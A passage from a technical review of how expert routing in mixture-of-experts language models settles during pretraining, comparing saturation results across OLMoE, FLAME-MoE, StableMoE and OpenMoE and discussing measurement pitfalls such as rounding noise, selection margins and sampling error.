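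| Did a token's routing probabilities change? | Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated per token | All logits | Replacements among experts with similar probabilities |
| Did some experts gain or lose tokens overall? | Load change | Counts per expert | Exchanges between experts |
| Did expert use become more even? | Entropy of expert load | Counts per expert | Which experts are busy |
| Did individual choices become more decisive? | Average entropy per token | All logits | Which experts each token favours |
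| Does routing separate known kinds of text? | Mutual information | Expert numbers and category labels | Experts exchanging roles, and categories nobody tested |
| Are different texts taking more similar routes? | Pathway edit distance between samples | Routing weights averaged over each sample | Samples moving to new experts together |
| Did the same tokens change in several layers? | Number of changed layers per token | Expert numbers | How much changed within each layer |
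| Is routing drifting, settling or oscillating? | Overlap between all pairs of checkpoints | Expert numbers | Changes between saved checkpoints |

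## How early do expert assignments settle during pretraining?

In OLMoE, FLAME-MoE and some smaller models, a token's experts early in training already overlap with its final ones far more than chance would predict, but a sizeable minority of assignments change afterwards. These results fall between those of two earlier studies that seem to give opposite answers. *StableMoE* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2022) found that many tokens still change experts near the end of training, whereas Xue and colleagues concluded that OpenMoE's routing hardly changes after a very early stage.

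### Tokens that change experts late

Dai and colleagues studied BASE Layer, an earlier mixture-of-experts design that sends each token to a single expert. Their model had one mixture-of-experts layer, halfway through the network, and trained for 60,000 steps on about 31 billion tokens. Every 500 steps, they recorded the expert assigned to each token in a validation text. For each token, they then found the last recording in which its expert differed from its final expert.

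After 20% of training, 40.9% of tokens would still change experts at least once. This share fell to 29.1% at the halfway point and 15.4% after 80% of training.

Requiring a token to keep its final expert at every later check is a much stricter test than router saturation. A token that goes to a different expert only once, at 90% of training, counts as unsettled until then. Suppose that two experts are nearly tied for a token, so that it has a 1% chance of going to the wrong one at any check. About 45% of such tokens would go to the wrong expert at least once in the second half of training, even though any single checkpoint would match the final one for about 98% of them.

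The same figures also give a minimum for saturation. If 40.9% of tokens still changed expert after the first 20% of training, the other 59.1% already had their final expert and kept it. Saturation was therefore at least 59% at that point, and by the same reasoning at least 71% halfway through training and 85% after 80% of training. These values are respectable compared with those in later papers that describe routing as settling early.

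BASE Layer also assigns a whole batch of tokens at once so that every expert gets the same number. A token's expert can therefore depend on the other tokens in the batch. If Dai and colleagues used this procedure on the validation text too, those other tokens may have caused some of the changes in assignment.

The StableMoE paper describes late changes in expert assignment as wasteful, because a token trains several experts but the finished model uses only one of them for that token. In its method, the router trains for the first 6,000 steps while a second, simpler router learns to imitate it from each token's identity alone. The simpler router then replaces it and stays frozen for the remaining 54,000 steps.

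Freezing the routing lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 20.04 to 19.41 for BASE Layer and from 19.48 to 19.28 for StableMoE. Freezing later, after 15,000 or 30,000 steps, gave slightly worse results of 19.34 and 19.41, so the extra time for learning a better routing didn't make up for the delay. But the frozen router also ignores context, unlike the one it replaces, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the gain comes from stability.

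Researchers still treat late changes in expert assignments as a problem. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025), for example, proposes reducing these changes by letting similar tokens influence each other's routing.

### OpenMoE's two tokens

Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's router spread text from different subject areas almost evenly over the experts, but sent any given token overwhelmingly to a few of them. The token "ed" went to the same few experts whether it came from "preferred" or "led", and the tokens most often sent to one expert included "have", "has" and "had". They concluded that routing depends mostly on the token's identity and little on its context.

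To find out when one model learned its routing, researchers plotted how often each expert received the tokens "ed" and "an" at several checkpoints. The plots almost completely overlapped, even though the training data and objective changed partway through. They inferred that the model probably learns its routing around the warm-up stage, when the learning rate is still rising, and then keeps it.

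They also suggested a reason. Once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending that token to an expert that hasn't been trained on it would make the prediction much worse, so training pushes the token back to the original expert. This explanation is plausible and would apply to any mixture-of-experts model, but they didn't test it.

The conclusion needs much more evidence than two tokens, "ed" and "an", from a vocabulary of about 256,000. Both are common, so their routing may well settle sooner than that of rare tokens. The plots also show totals over all occurrences of a token, so they would miss cases where occurrences swapped experts with each other.

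Nor could these checkpoints show that routing settles during warm-up. The first one comes 18% of the way through OpenMoE's training.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Dai and colleagues counted every token that changed experts even briefly, while Xue and colleagues looked at average behaviour for two very common tokens. Both studies also tie routing to token identity. In StableMoE, a router that sees only the token's identity could assign tokens to experts.

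### What OLMoE's checkpoints show

Muennighoff and colleagues measured saturation on all the tokens in their C4 sample. In the layers with the highest values, top-8 saturation was about 60% at the first of their four earlier checkpoints and about 80% at the last, which came 40% of the way through training. The top-ranked expert took longer to settle than the set of top eight experts.

The OLMoE paper describes its first checkpoint as 1% of pretraining, "5000 steps or 20B tokens", but 5,000 steps is 0.4%, and 1% would be about 12,000 steps. The step count is probably right, because the earliest file in Ai2's published routing records is for step 5,000. The next three files match the stated 10%, 20% and 40% well. Expert assignments therefore reached the reported level of settling slightly earlier than the 1% label suggests.

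The saturation figures, corrected for chance, can be used to estimate how much routing slowed down later in training. If agreement above chance shrank by the same proportion in every equal stretch of training, and 77% of it survived the last 60% of training, about 65% would survive the whole run, compared with the measured 54%. Saturation at step 5,000 would then be about 69% before correcting for chance.

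The actual value is lower, at about 60%, so under this simple model routing changed about twice as fast before the 40% mark as after it, which is a modest slowdown. The estimate is crude because both inputs are rounded maximums and may come from different layers.

### Smaller models and shorter runs

Kang and colleagues report that in the largest FLAME-MoE model, most layers passed 70% saturation by the midpoint of training. Saturation rose sharply "within the first few thousand steps", which they take as a sign that routing settles early. But the whole run lasted only 11,029 steps, and three thousand steps is more than a quarter of that, so "early" refers to a larger share of training here than in OLMoE.

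They also found that routing saturated more slowly in larger FLAME-MoE models, especially in the early layers. They suggest that larger models keep more freedom to refine their routing, which might help them learn complex patterns.

Simpler explanations need to be ruled out first. The larger models trained for longer, so at the 10% mark the smallest model had about 4 billion tokens left to train on and the largest about 21 billion. A token in the largest model therefore had much more time to change experts before the final comparison. But the largest model had also made about five times as many updates by the 10% mark, so it had had more time to settle. The larger models also have more layers, which may partly explain why more of their shallow layers start out low.

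In *On DeepSeekMoE*, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with 158 million and 679 million parameters on 6.5 and 26.2 billion tokens. After 5% of training, about 60% of routing decisions matched the final ones in the model design that matched most. This figure is an average over layers, whereas the "up to" figure for OLMoE is for the layers that matched most.

They trained four designs at each size, with and without shared experts, and with either softmax or normalised sigmoid gating to turn router logits into weights. Normalised sigmoid gating, which DeepSeek-V3 uses, maps each logit separately to a number between 0 and 1, then divides by the total. At both sizes, the models with sigmoid gating reached high saturation sooner and had clearly lower router change rates.

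Both functions keep the logits in the same order, so they would choose the same experts from the same logits. The difference must come from how the functions affect training.

A router that changes less between every pair of checkpoints will normally also agree more with its final state at any point in training. The saturation and change-rate results are therefore not separate evidence that sigmoid gating makes routing settle earlier. Both could mean that routing changes less throughout training, without settling any earlier.

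In the 158-million-parameter model without shared experts, sigmoid gating made routing more stable but lowered perplexity only from 13.63 to 13.61. Dai and colleagues got a much larger gain from freezing the router, so this result is some reason to doubt that late changes in routing always hurt performance.

### Putting the results on one scale

To compare these results, we need to know what share of training was complete, how many tokens the model had seen, and how much training was left before the final checkpoint.

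| Model | Share of training | Tokens seen | Tokens still to come | Agreement with final routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE Layer | 20% | 6 billion | 25 billion | At least 59% (one expert per token) |
| BASE Layer | 50% | 15 billion | 15 billion | At least 71% (one expert per token) |
| OpenMoE-8B/32E | 18% | 200 billion | 900 billion | Nearly complete for two tokens |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.4% | 21 billion | 5.1 trillion | Up to about 60% (top 8) |
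| OLMoE-1B-7B | 40% | 2.1 trillion | 3.1 trillion | Up to about 80% (top 8) |
| Largest FLAME-MoE | 50% | 12 billion | 12 billion | Above 70% in most layers |
| 158M and 679M models | 5% | 0.3 and 1.3 billion | 6 and 25 billion | Up to about 60%, averaged over layers |

Nguyen and colleagues write that their 60%, measured 5% of the way through training, matches the OLMoE result. The match is not evidence that routing follows the same timetable in their models and OLMoE, because the two figures come from very different points in training. As a share of training, 5% is about twelve times as late as OLMoE's first checkpoint. But by then their larger model had been trained on only a sixteenth as many tokens as OLMoE had at that checkpoint, and their smaller model on about 1/65 as many.

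The amount of training still to come matters at least as much. After its early routing was recorded, OLMoE trained on another 5.1 trillion tokens, about 200 times as many as remained for the 679-million-parameter model. Among the percentage results in the table, OLMoE's first is the strongest evidence that some early assignments last.

Matching token counts isn't enough to make saturation comparable between FLAME-MoE and OLMoE. The ninth checkpoint of the largest FLAME-MoE model was trained on about as many tokens as OLMoE's first, but its saturation is bound to be high because only 2.3 billion tokens of training remain. If the model had trained for another 5 trillion tokens, its saturation at the same checkpoint would almost certainly be lower.

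Comparisons within a single run avoid these problems, so we can still compare layers or values of k. We can also compare softmax and sigmoid gating, because the paired models differ only in gating and train for equally long. Across projects, we can conclude little more than that early routing agrees with final routing well above chance, and that routing continued to change after the midpoint of every measured run.

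A fairer comparison would use pairs of checkpoints in which the second has had twice as much training as the first. The midpoint and end of FLAME-MoE's training make one such pair. OLMoE provides a second pair at only slightly higher token counts, steps 5,000 and 10,000, and a much later pair, steps 245,000 and 490,000. Comparing how much the expert choices overlap within each pair would show whether doubling the training changes routing less in a long run than in a short one, or less late in training than early. The comparison would still have to correct for chance, since OLMoE's router chooses eight experts and FLAME-MoE's chooses six.

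### Does the top expert settle first or last?

The two projects report opposite effects of k, the number of top-ranked experts compared. In OLMoE, the top-ranked expert settles more slowly than the set of eight, whereas in FLAME-MoE the scores are higher when k is smaller.

Chance overlap is 12.5% for eight experts and 1.6% for one, which explains a little of OLMoE's result. If both had the same agreement after correcting for chance, a top-8 saturation of 60% would correspond to a top-1 saturation of 55%. In FLAME-MoE, the larger sets score lower even though chance overlap raises their scores more, so correcting for chance would widen the disagreement.

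Only FLAME-MoE's k = 8 scores are ambiguous, because the router chooses six experts and the other two could be the shared experts. Counting the shared experts would raise those scores, but the reported scores are lower for larger k, so Kang and colleagues probably counted the router's eight top-ranked experts.

The disagreement with OLMoE remains even if we ignore k = 8. The scores for k = 1, 2 and 4 involve only experts that the router chose, and Kang and colleagues describe the same pattern across all their settings.

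Both results could be right, because the answer depends on how the router's scores are spaced. Suppose the router gives one token's top expert a score of 5.0 and the next experts 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and so on. Small changes to the individual scores would leave the top expert the same, but experts further down would easily change places, including those at the cut-off. Suppose another token's top eight experts score between 3.0 and 2.7, and its ninth scores 2.0. The same small changes would often change its top expert but almost never its set of eight.

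OLMoE's result would follow if most tokens were like the second one, and FLAME-MoE's if most were like the first. Anyone who saves the router logits can check this by comparing the logit gap between the first- and second-ranked experts with the gap at the cut-off, between the last expert selected and the first one left out.

The stage of training may matter too. The whole FLAME-MoE run ended at about the point where OLMoE's public checkpoints begin. The top expert may settle first in the opening phase, while over the following trillions of tokens the experts may keep changing rank within a fairly settled set. An easy way to check would be to compare OLMoE's steps 5,000 and 10,000 at k = 1 and k = 8. If the top expert is more stable than the top-8 set between those steps but not later, the stage of training is the likely reason.

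### Later layers settle earlier

Studies agree much more about depth. In OLMoE, later layers saturate earlier, and the first layer, layer 0, is far slower than all the others. Nguyen and colleagues found the same in their 679-million-parameter models, including the slow layer 0. Deeper layers also generally settle faster in FLAME-MoE, which has no experts in its first layer, so slow settling isn't limited to layer 0.

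It is still unclear why expert assignments settle slowly in the first layer. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with the slow load balancing that DeepSeekMoE's developers saw in that layer. If tokens keep changing experts, one expert may suddenly receive much more data than the others, which makes it harder to keep the loads even.

This would explain why slow settling causes poor balance, but not why the first layer settles slowly. The link to balance is also doubtful, because Nguyen and colleagues found that their models used experts most evenly in the initial layers, where routing was slowest to settle. So tokens can keep changing experts for a long time in a layer with well-balanced loads.

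In OLMoE, experts in later layers are more closely tied to particular tokens, and their routing depends more on the token about to be predicted than on the current input token. Muennighoff and colleagues note the parallel with saturation but don't claim that one causes the other. Vectors in late layers have to support a prediction from a fixed vocabulary, which could provide a more stable signal for routing.

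But if token identity alone were enough to make routing stable, layer 0 should be among the quickest layers to settle. Its vectors are closest to the input token, which also comes from a fixed vocabulary.

A third possibility is that near-ties at the cut-off are more common in layer 0 than in other layers. Comparing selection margins between layers would test this.

Shared experts may also reduce the differences in saturation between layers. Nguyen and colleagues found smaller differences in the models that had them. The shared experts might take over general processing that the first layer's router would otherwise keep reassigning. However, those models choose six experts instead of eight, which also changes the chance overlap, and FLAME-MoE still shows the depth pattern even though it has shared experts.

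### Three phases of load balance

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, followed OLMoE through 20 checkpoints, many more than the saturation study used. He looked at expert loads rather than individual assignments, and described them with a model from game theory called a congestion game, in which each player picks a resource that becomes less attractive as more players use it. Here the tokens are the players and the experts are the resources.

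The model predicts the share of tokens that each expert receives:

$$\mu_i \propto \exp(q_i - \gamma \mu_i)$$

In this formula, $\mu_i$ is the load of expert *i* and $q_i$ is its average router logit, which represents its attractiveness. The congestion coefficient γ sets how strongly a heavy load on an expert reduces routing to it. At each checkpoint, Mouzouni calculated the loads and average logits from a short text and fitted γ to them. If γ is high, the loads are more even than the average logits alone would suggest.

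| Phase | Steps | Tokens seen | Congestion coefficient, averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 5,000 to 50,000 | 21 to 210 billion | Rises from 14 to a peak of 36–39, then falls to 33 |
| Stabilisation | 100,000 to 400,000 | 0.4 to 1.7 trillion | Between 24 and 28 |
| Relaxation | 500,000 to the end | 2.1 to 5.1 trillion | Falls from 22 to 8.5 |

The peak comes between steps 30,000 and 40,000, about 3% of the way through training. In Mouzouni's interpretation, the router mainly learns to spread tokens evenly at first, then gives up some of that balance to send tokens to the most suitable experts once the experts have developed different roles.

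The surge is better supported, because two measures that don't depend on the game changed over the same steps. Routing entropy, which here seems to measure how even the loads are, rose from 92% to 97% of its maximum, and the gap between the highest and lowest average logits narrowed from 4.1 to 2.6.

The relaxation depends much more on the fitted coefficient, γ. Entropy fell only from 98.0% to 97.4% while γ dropped by more than half. Mouzouni proves that when loads are nearly even, the congestion term is almost the same for every expert and cancels out. This makes γ hard to estimate from the end of the surge onwards, when loads were nearly even. In a test on artificial data, the typical error in recovering a known γ was 14% with moderate noise in the average logits and 63% with more noise.

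Each checkpoint's estimate also comes from very little text: at most 50 short texts with 673 tokens in total, or about 84 assignments per expert in each layer. In layers 12 to 15, the fitted coefficient stays near zero throughout training, so the fitted model doesn't describe those layers at all. For the finished OLMoE, the paper also lists coefficients by groups of layers, based on what appears to be a larger text sample. These average about 18 over all 16 layers, instead of 8.5. A fall from 36 to 18 would be much smaller than one from 36 to 8.5.

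Mouzouni reports a similar rise and fall in OpenMoE. The coefficient is zero at 200, 400 and 600 billion tokens, 3.3 at 800 billion, 35.6 at 1 trillion and 27.3 at 1.1 trillion. He interprets this as replicating the OLMoE pattern after a dormant phase. But OpenMoE's training recipe changed at 780 billion tokens, between the last zero and the first positive value. The new recipe explains the surge at least as well as a natural phase of training does. Only one checkpoint shows the later fall.

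In OLMoE, as in the smaller models, the first layer settled slowly but did not end up with especially uneven loads. In the finished model, the total difference from perfectly even loads is 0.24 in layer 0 and between 0.35 and 0.38 in the last four layers (12 to 15).

None of this shows how many tokens changed experts. Assignments may have kept changing while the coefficient was stable, and a change in the coefficient may involve only a few tokens. The rise in entropy does suggest that some tokens changed experts soon after step 5,000, since the loads couldn't have become more even otherwise.

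The saturation study has no measurements from the surge, which falls entirely between its first two checkpoints, at steps 5,000 and 120,000. Ten of OLMoE's public checkpoints cover the surge from start to finish. The router change rate between those ten would show whether the surge involved widespread reassignment or only a small adjustment in the loads.

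## How much of a measured change comes from the router itself?

A token can switch experts between two checkpoints even if the router hasn't changed. The router scores the token's hidden state, the vector that reaches it, and training changes everything that produces this vector, including the attention steps and the experts in earlier layers. A routing trace records only which experts were chosen, not whether the router or its input changed. Some switches may also come from rounding noise or the particular choice of probe text.

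### Splitting the change in two

A layer's router logits are the router matrix *W* times the hidden state *h*. For two checkpoints, A and B, the change in a token's logits is:

$$W_B h_B - W_A h_A = \underbrace{(W_B - W_A)\,h_A}_{\text{router term}} + \underbrace{W_B\,(h_B - h_A)}_{\text{hidden-state term}}$$

The router term is the change in scores from giving the old hidden state to the new router instead of the old router. The hidden-state term is the further change from keeping the new router and replacing the old hidden state with the new one.

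We could equally well change the hidden state first, which gives a router term of $(W_B - W_A)h_B$ and a hidden-state term of $W_A(h_B - h_A)$. The two versions are close if little has changed, but can differ a lot over a long stretch of training. Reporting both shows how much the answer depends on the arbitrary choice of order.

Only differences between logits affect routing, so it's best to subtract each term's average over the 64 experts before comparing the sizes of the terms. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same step for the router matrix, subtracting the average row from every row.

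The rows of a router matrix can point in similar directions. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) compares two models that differ only in how they balanced expert load during training. In the three layers examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows (1 means the same direction) was 0.57 to 0.63 with a load-balancing loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with balancing biases. OLMoE uses a load-balancing loss, so comparing its raw router matrices between checkpoints could show a large change shared by all the rows that never affected which experts a token went to.

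The hidden-state term can be large on its own. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 8 active experts per token, with a compressed version that stores most weights at lower precision. The router weights stayed the same, so the router term was zero, but the top-ranked expert changed in 31.0% of cases and the set of 8 active experts changed in 86.8%.

Changes in earlier routers can also produce a large hidden-state term. In layer 10, the hidden state depends on which experts processed the text in layers 0 to 9, so it includes the effects of changes in those ten routers. Layer 0 is the easiest layer to interpret because it has no routers before it. It is also the slowest to settle in OLMoE.

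### Swapping routers between checkpoints

Applying one checkpoint's router to another's hidden states can help show whether a change in expert choices comes from the router or from its inputs. Pairing the old and new routers with the old and new hidden states gives four sets of expert choices. If the old router still chooses the old experts when given the new hidden states, the router's own change probably caused the switch to new experts.

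The test takes little compute because OLMoE's routers are so small. A researcher can load the routers from several old checkpoints alongside the new model and use them to score its hidden states during the same forward pass, which avoids having to save about 65 GB of hidden states per million tokens. The old routers should only produce scores and not direct tokens, because a different choice in one layer would change the hidden states in all later layers.

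Switches between experts can't always be divided into a percentage caused by the router and a percentage caused by the hidden states. Suppose expert 4 leads expert 5 by 0.5, and the router term and the hidden-state term each raise expert 5's relative score by 0.3. Neither change alone would switch the choice to expert 5, but together they do. A study should therefore count switches that need both changes separately from those that either change alone would cause.

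A bigger problem is that the router and the hidden states may have changed together. In a toy example, the router has two experts and k = 1. At the early checkpoint, the hidden state is (2, 1), and the router's rows are (1, 0) for expert 1 and (0, 1) for expert 2. By the late checkpoint, the two coordinates have swapped throughout the model, so the hidden state is (1, 2), and the rows are (0, 1) for expert 1 and (1, 0) for expert 2.

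| Router | Hidden state | Expert 1's score | Expert 2's score | Chosen expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | Early | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Early | Late | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Late | Late | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The token goes to expert 1 at both checkpoints, but both swaps send it to expert 2. The router term and the hidden-state term are both large and cancel exactly. Real training is unlikely to swap coordinates so neatly, but the terms also cancel if the hidden states gradually rotate and the router rotates with them.

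Comparing checkpoints that are close together reduces this problem. Another option is to use half of the documents to find the rotation that best maps the new hidden states onto the old ones, then apply the old router to the rotated hidden states from the other half. If this restores the old choices, the model has mostly changed how it represents the text rather than how it divides the text among experts.

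### Routers and experts change together

Ahrac and colleagues give a reason to expect such joint changes. Let $r_i$ be the router's row for expert *i*, and $u_k$ the input weights of one neuron inside that expert. When the expert processes a token with hidden state *h*, the gradients of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ are:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\,h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_k} = \delta_{i,k}\,h^\top$$

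The scalars $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ differ, but both gradients lie along *h*. Over many steps, the router row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states sent to that expert. AdamW rescales each coordinate separately, so the updates don't lie exactly along *h*. Aligned weights are therefore likely but not guaranteed.

Ahrac and colleagues also argue that a token doesn't affect the router rows of experts it isn't sent to, except through the load-balancing loss. That is true if the softmax covers only the chosen experts. OLMoE's softmax covers all 64, as *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) also describes, so the unchosen experts' logits affect the weights given to the chosen experts. The unchosen experts' rows therefore get some gradient from the prediction error too, which makes each row's history in OLMoE less specific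 to its own expert.

If the argument is right, tokens with a higher router score for an expert should also produce a stronger response inside it. Ahrac and colleagues tested this at eleven OLMoE checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1.22 million, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. For each of the expert's two input matrices, "gate" and "up", they calculated the rank correlation between the router score and the size of the expert's response before its activation function.

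Both correlations were already positive at step 5,000. The gate correlation rose until step 20,000, while the up correlation started close to its highest measured value. Both then declined but stayed positive.

To see the start of training, they measured six checkpoints of their own model, from initialisation to step 40,000, or about 94 billion tokens. The correlation again rose early and then partly declined. They also randomly reassigned the router rows to other experts in the same layer and recalculated the correlation, averaging over twenty permutations. After initialisation, the correlation was higher for the true pairs than for the permuted ones, and higher than for pairs of tokens and experts that the router hadn't chosen. It is therefore unlikely to arise only because some tokens produce high scores and strong responses everywhere. They ran the permutation control only on their own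 model, so the evidence that the correlation depends on matching each router row to its own expert is weaker for OLMoE.

It isn't clear why the correlation declines. Load-balancing gradients may contribute, because they push all the router rows in similar directions, but they can't be the whole explanation. The correlation also declined in Ahrac and colleagues' own model, which balanced its load with biases that send no gradients to the router.

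Another experiment suggests that the experts use the same information as the router. Ahrac and colleagues fixed the expert choices and routing weights, then removed the part of each chosen expert's input that lay along its router row. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for 32 control directions. Removing the router direction raised the loss more than removing any of the controls in only one layer, so that direction is important to the experts but usually not uniquely so.

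They also replaced the learned router with a running average of the hidden states sent to each expert, and assigned tokens by their similarity to these averages. Training perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. A router that does little more than follow the hidden states can therefore nearly match the learned router's perplexity.

This makes it hard to attribute a changed assignment to either the router or the hidden states. If the hidden states drift, the router rows and the experts' input weights probably drift after them. The decomposition still describes the change in scores correctly, but a large router term may be a response to changes elsewhere in the model.

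### Selection margins

The set of chosen experts changes only if an unchosen expert's logit overtakes a chosen expert's, whichever term moves the logits. For chosen expert *i* and unchosen expert *j*, *j*'s logit must rise relative to *i*'s by more than the gap between them. The smallest such gap is the selection margin.

If every logit moves by less than half the margin, no unselected expert can overtake a selected one, so the set of selected experts stays the same. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (both 2026) state this condition. With a margin of 0.5, for example, changes below 0.25 cannot alter the set, but larger changes may.

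#### A switch that hardly matters

Suppose the eight experts selected for an OLMoE token have routing weights of 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The ninth expert's logit is 0.002 below the eighth's, so its softmax value is also about 0.01. If the ninth expert's logit rises by 0.003, it replaces the eighth expert.

The layer's output loses 0.01 times the old expert's output and gains about 0.01 times the new one's. If all the experts' outputs have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, the change is about 4% of the length of the layer's output. It would be smaller if the two experts produced similar outputs for the token. But the token's overlap falls to 87.5%, and the token no longer counts as an exact match.

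A small change can still affect later layers. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) changed only how the expert outputs in DeepSeek-V4-Flash were rounded and added up. With three of the four methods tested, expert choices differed from the standard run's in all 192 trials. The model was generating text in these trials, so some of the differences may come from runs producing different words, which a fixed probe text prevents.

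#### Reporting overlap by margin

Near-ties and real reassignments can produce the same average overlap. Grouping tokens by selection margin separates them, as in this invented example:

| Tokens | Share of tokens | Overlap in layer P | Overlap in layer Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 40% | 88% | 95% |
| Wide margin | 60% | 99.7% | 95% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 95% |

In layer P, nearly every token with a narrow margin has changed one expert, while tokens with wider margins have kept theirs. In layer Q, tokens with wide margins have changed experts as often as those with narrow margins, so the router's scores must have moved much further than in layer P. Logits can grow during training, so it's better to divide each margin by the spread of the token's logits before grouping tokens by margin.

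If a token's eighth- and ninth-ranked experts swap places, seven of its eight selected experts stay the same, so overlap is still 87.5%. OLMoE's saturation at step 5,000 is about 60%, which means that an average of about 3.2 experts per token differ from the final set. Near-ties could explain this only if many tokens had several experts with router scores close to the cut-off. Reporting how highly each new expert had ranked at the earlier checkpoint would help test this.

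In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small models repeatedly with the same data and starting values, but split the work differently between processors, which changes the rounding. Margins predicted which routing choices would differ between runs well at step 16, when the median margin of the choices that differed was 380 to 700 times smaller than that of the others. From step 128, margins predicted the differences only weakly, because the parameters themselves had diverged.

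Near-ties, which Xin defined as margins below 1% of the spread, also became more common with more experts, rising from 2.7% of choices with 8 experts to 23.3% with 64. These figures come from the first 32 steps of training, and the model with 64 experts used 16 per token, so OLMoE's share may be quite different.

### The numerical noise floor

Rounding can send tokens to different experts even when the parameters are identical. *QUADS* (2026) found that the programs Megatron-LM and SGLang produced different activations in layer 1 from the same inputs. The hidden-state term can therefore be above zero when training has changed nothing.

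In reinforcement learning, SGLang often generates the text and Megatron trains on it. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on routing by running Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems through both. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

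| Comparison | Model | Difference in expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang and Megatron | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 10% of choices |
| NVIDIA and AMD, both in bfloat16 | OLMoE, first layer | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA in bfloat16, AMD in 32-bit arithmetic | OLMoE, first layer | 7.1% |
| NVIDIA in bfloat16, AMD in 16-bit FP16 | OLMoE, first layer | 7.4% |

Changing the precision affected OLMoE's routing much more than changing the GPU. Using higher precision for only some checkpoints would therefore make a comparison worse, even if those traces were individually more accurate. Rounding differences probably change routing more in later layers, since they can build up from one layer to the next.

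Ma and colleagues also found that 94% of tokens had a different expert set in at least one layer. If the differences were independent across Qwen3-30B-A3B's 48 layers, a 10% rate per layer would affect more than 99% of tokens. The observed share is lower, so the differences seem to be somewhat concentrated in certain tokens, as one would expect if some tokens have more near-ties between experts.

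Direct measurements of how batching affects routing are harder to find. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that changing the batch made another model, gpt-oss-20b, produce an average of 3.8 different outputs in five repeats, but the test didn't record which experts the router chose.

Noise of this size can't explain most of the changes in saturation. If 10% of choices differ, each by only one of its eight experts, overlap falls by 1.25 percentage points, far less than the 40-point gap between 60% saturation and full agreement. But the same noise would lower exact-set match by 10 points, and it could account for all of a 1% router change rate between neighbouring checkpoints.

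#### Tracing one checkpoint twice

The floor can be measured by recording the same checkpoint twice and comparing the recordings layer by layer, with the same measures used for two different checkpoints. The second run should use a different batch size or type of GPU, because an identical run may round the same way and give exactly the same trace. Two different checkpoints have different parameters, so their rounding errors differ even when the settings are the same.

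This is worth doing for both an early and a late checkpoint, since near-ties may be more common at one of them. A change between checkpoints is convincing only if it is well above the floor for that layer.

Exact integer arithmetic could remove hardware noise. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents software that supports OLMoE and gave identical outputs on the different processors tested. Exact arithmetic wouldn't make near-ties between experts more meaningful, because a tiny change from training could still change which expert the router chooses.

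### Rounding during training

Rounding also affects the training run, and tracing a finished checkpoint twice doesn't measure this effect. In Xin's main model, which routes to 4 of 16 experts, changing how the work was split, starting at the first training step, made 92% of expert sets different by the end, though the loss was about the same.

Xin also resumed one run from saved checkpoints with slightly different rounding. When the change came 10% of the way through training, 58–61% of the final expert sets differed from the original run's, compared with 15% when it came at 84%. The later run had less time to diverge, with about 200 steps left, but runs that differed from the start had diverged in most of their choices by step 128. Routing therefore seems to have become less sensitive as training progressed.

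This suggests that many reassignments in early training are partly arbitrary, because different rounding would have sent the same tokens to other experts. However, Xin's models trained on only 20 million tokens, about a thousandth of what OLMoE had trained on by its first public checkpoint. OLMoE may already have been past its most sensitive phase by then.

### Sampling error

Because tokens in the same document resemble one another, they tell us less than the same number of independent tokens would. If each document has *m* tokens and the correlation between two tokens' overlap scores in the same document is ρ, *n* tokens are worth about:

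$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 500 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.02 between tokens in the same document, a million tokens provide about as much information as 91,000 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would make the confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Resampling whole documents avoids estimating ρ. It requires two counts for each document, the number of matching experts and the number of tokens. Each draw selects as many documents as the original sample, at random and with repeats allowed, and the overlap is calculated from their totals. The middle 95% of the results from a thousand draws gives an interval. Each draw should use the same documents for every checkpoint or layer, so that the differences between them also get proper intervals.

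Fuadi and colleagues resampled whole questions in this way. Zhou and colleagues split both their exploration and checking sets into two fixed halves, with 32 documents per subject in each. These checks cover variation in the text but can't show whether another training run would give the same result.

#### Common and rare tokens

A few common tokens can skew the average overlap, and adding documents won't correct this. If those tokens make up a quarter of the text and have an overlap of 80%, while all the others have 55%, the average is 61%, even though almost every token in the vocabulary is at 55%.

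Ahrac and colleagues found a similar pattern in prediction error when they compared their running-average router with a learned one. The extra error was largest for the rarest tenth of the tokens being predicted and disappeared for the most common ones. Routing may not follow the same pattern, but this result shows that an average over all tokens can hide large differences between rare and common ones.

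Researchers can calculate the overlap for each token type, average over types, and report the result alongside the usual figure. Types with only a few occurrences give very noisy values, so it's better to group types by frequency. Counting how many documents contain each type also helps, since a surname that appears 200 times in one article is still evidence from only one article.

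## What keeps changing after expert assignments have settled?

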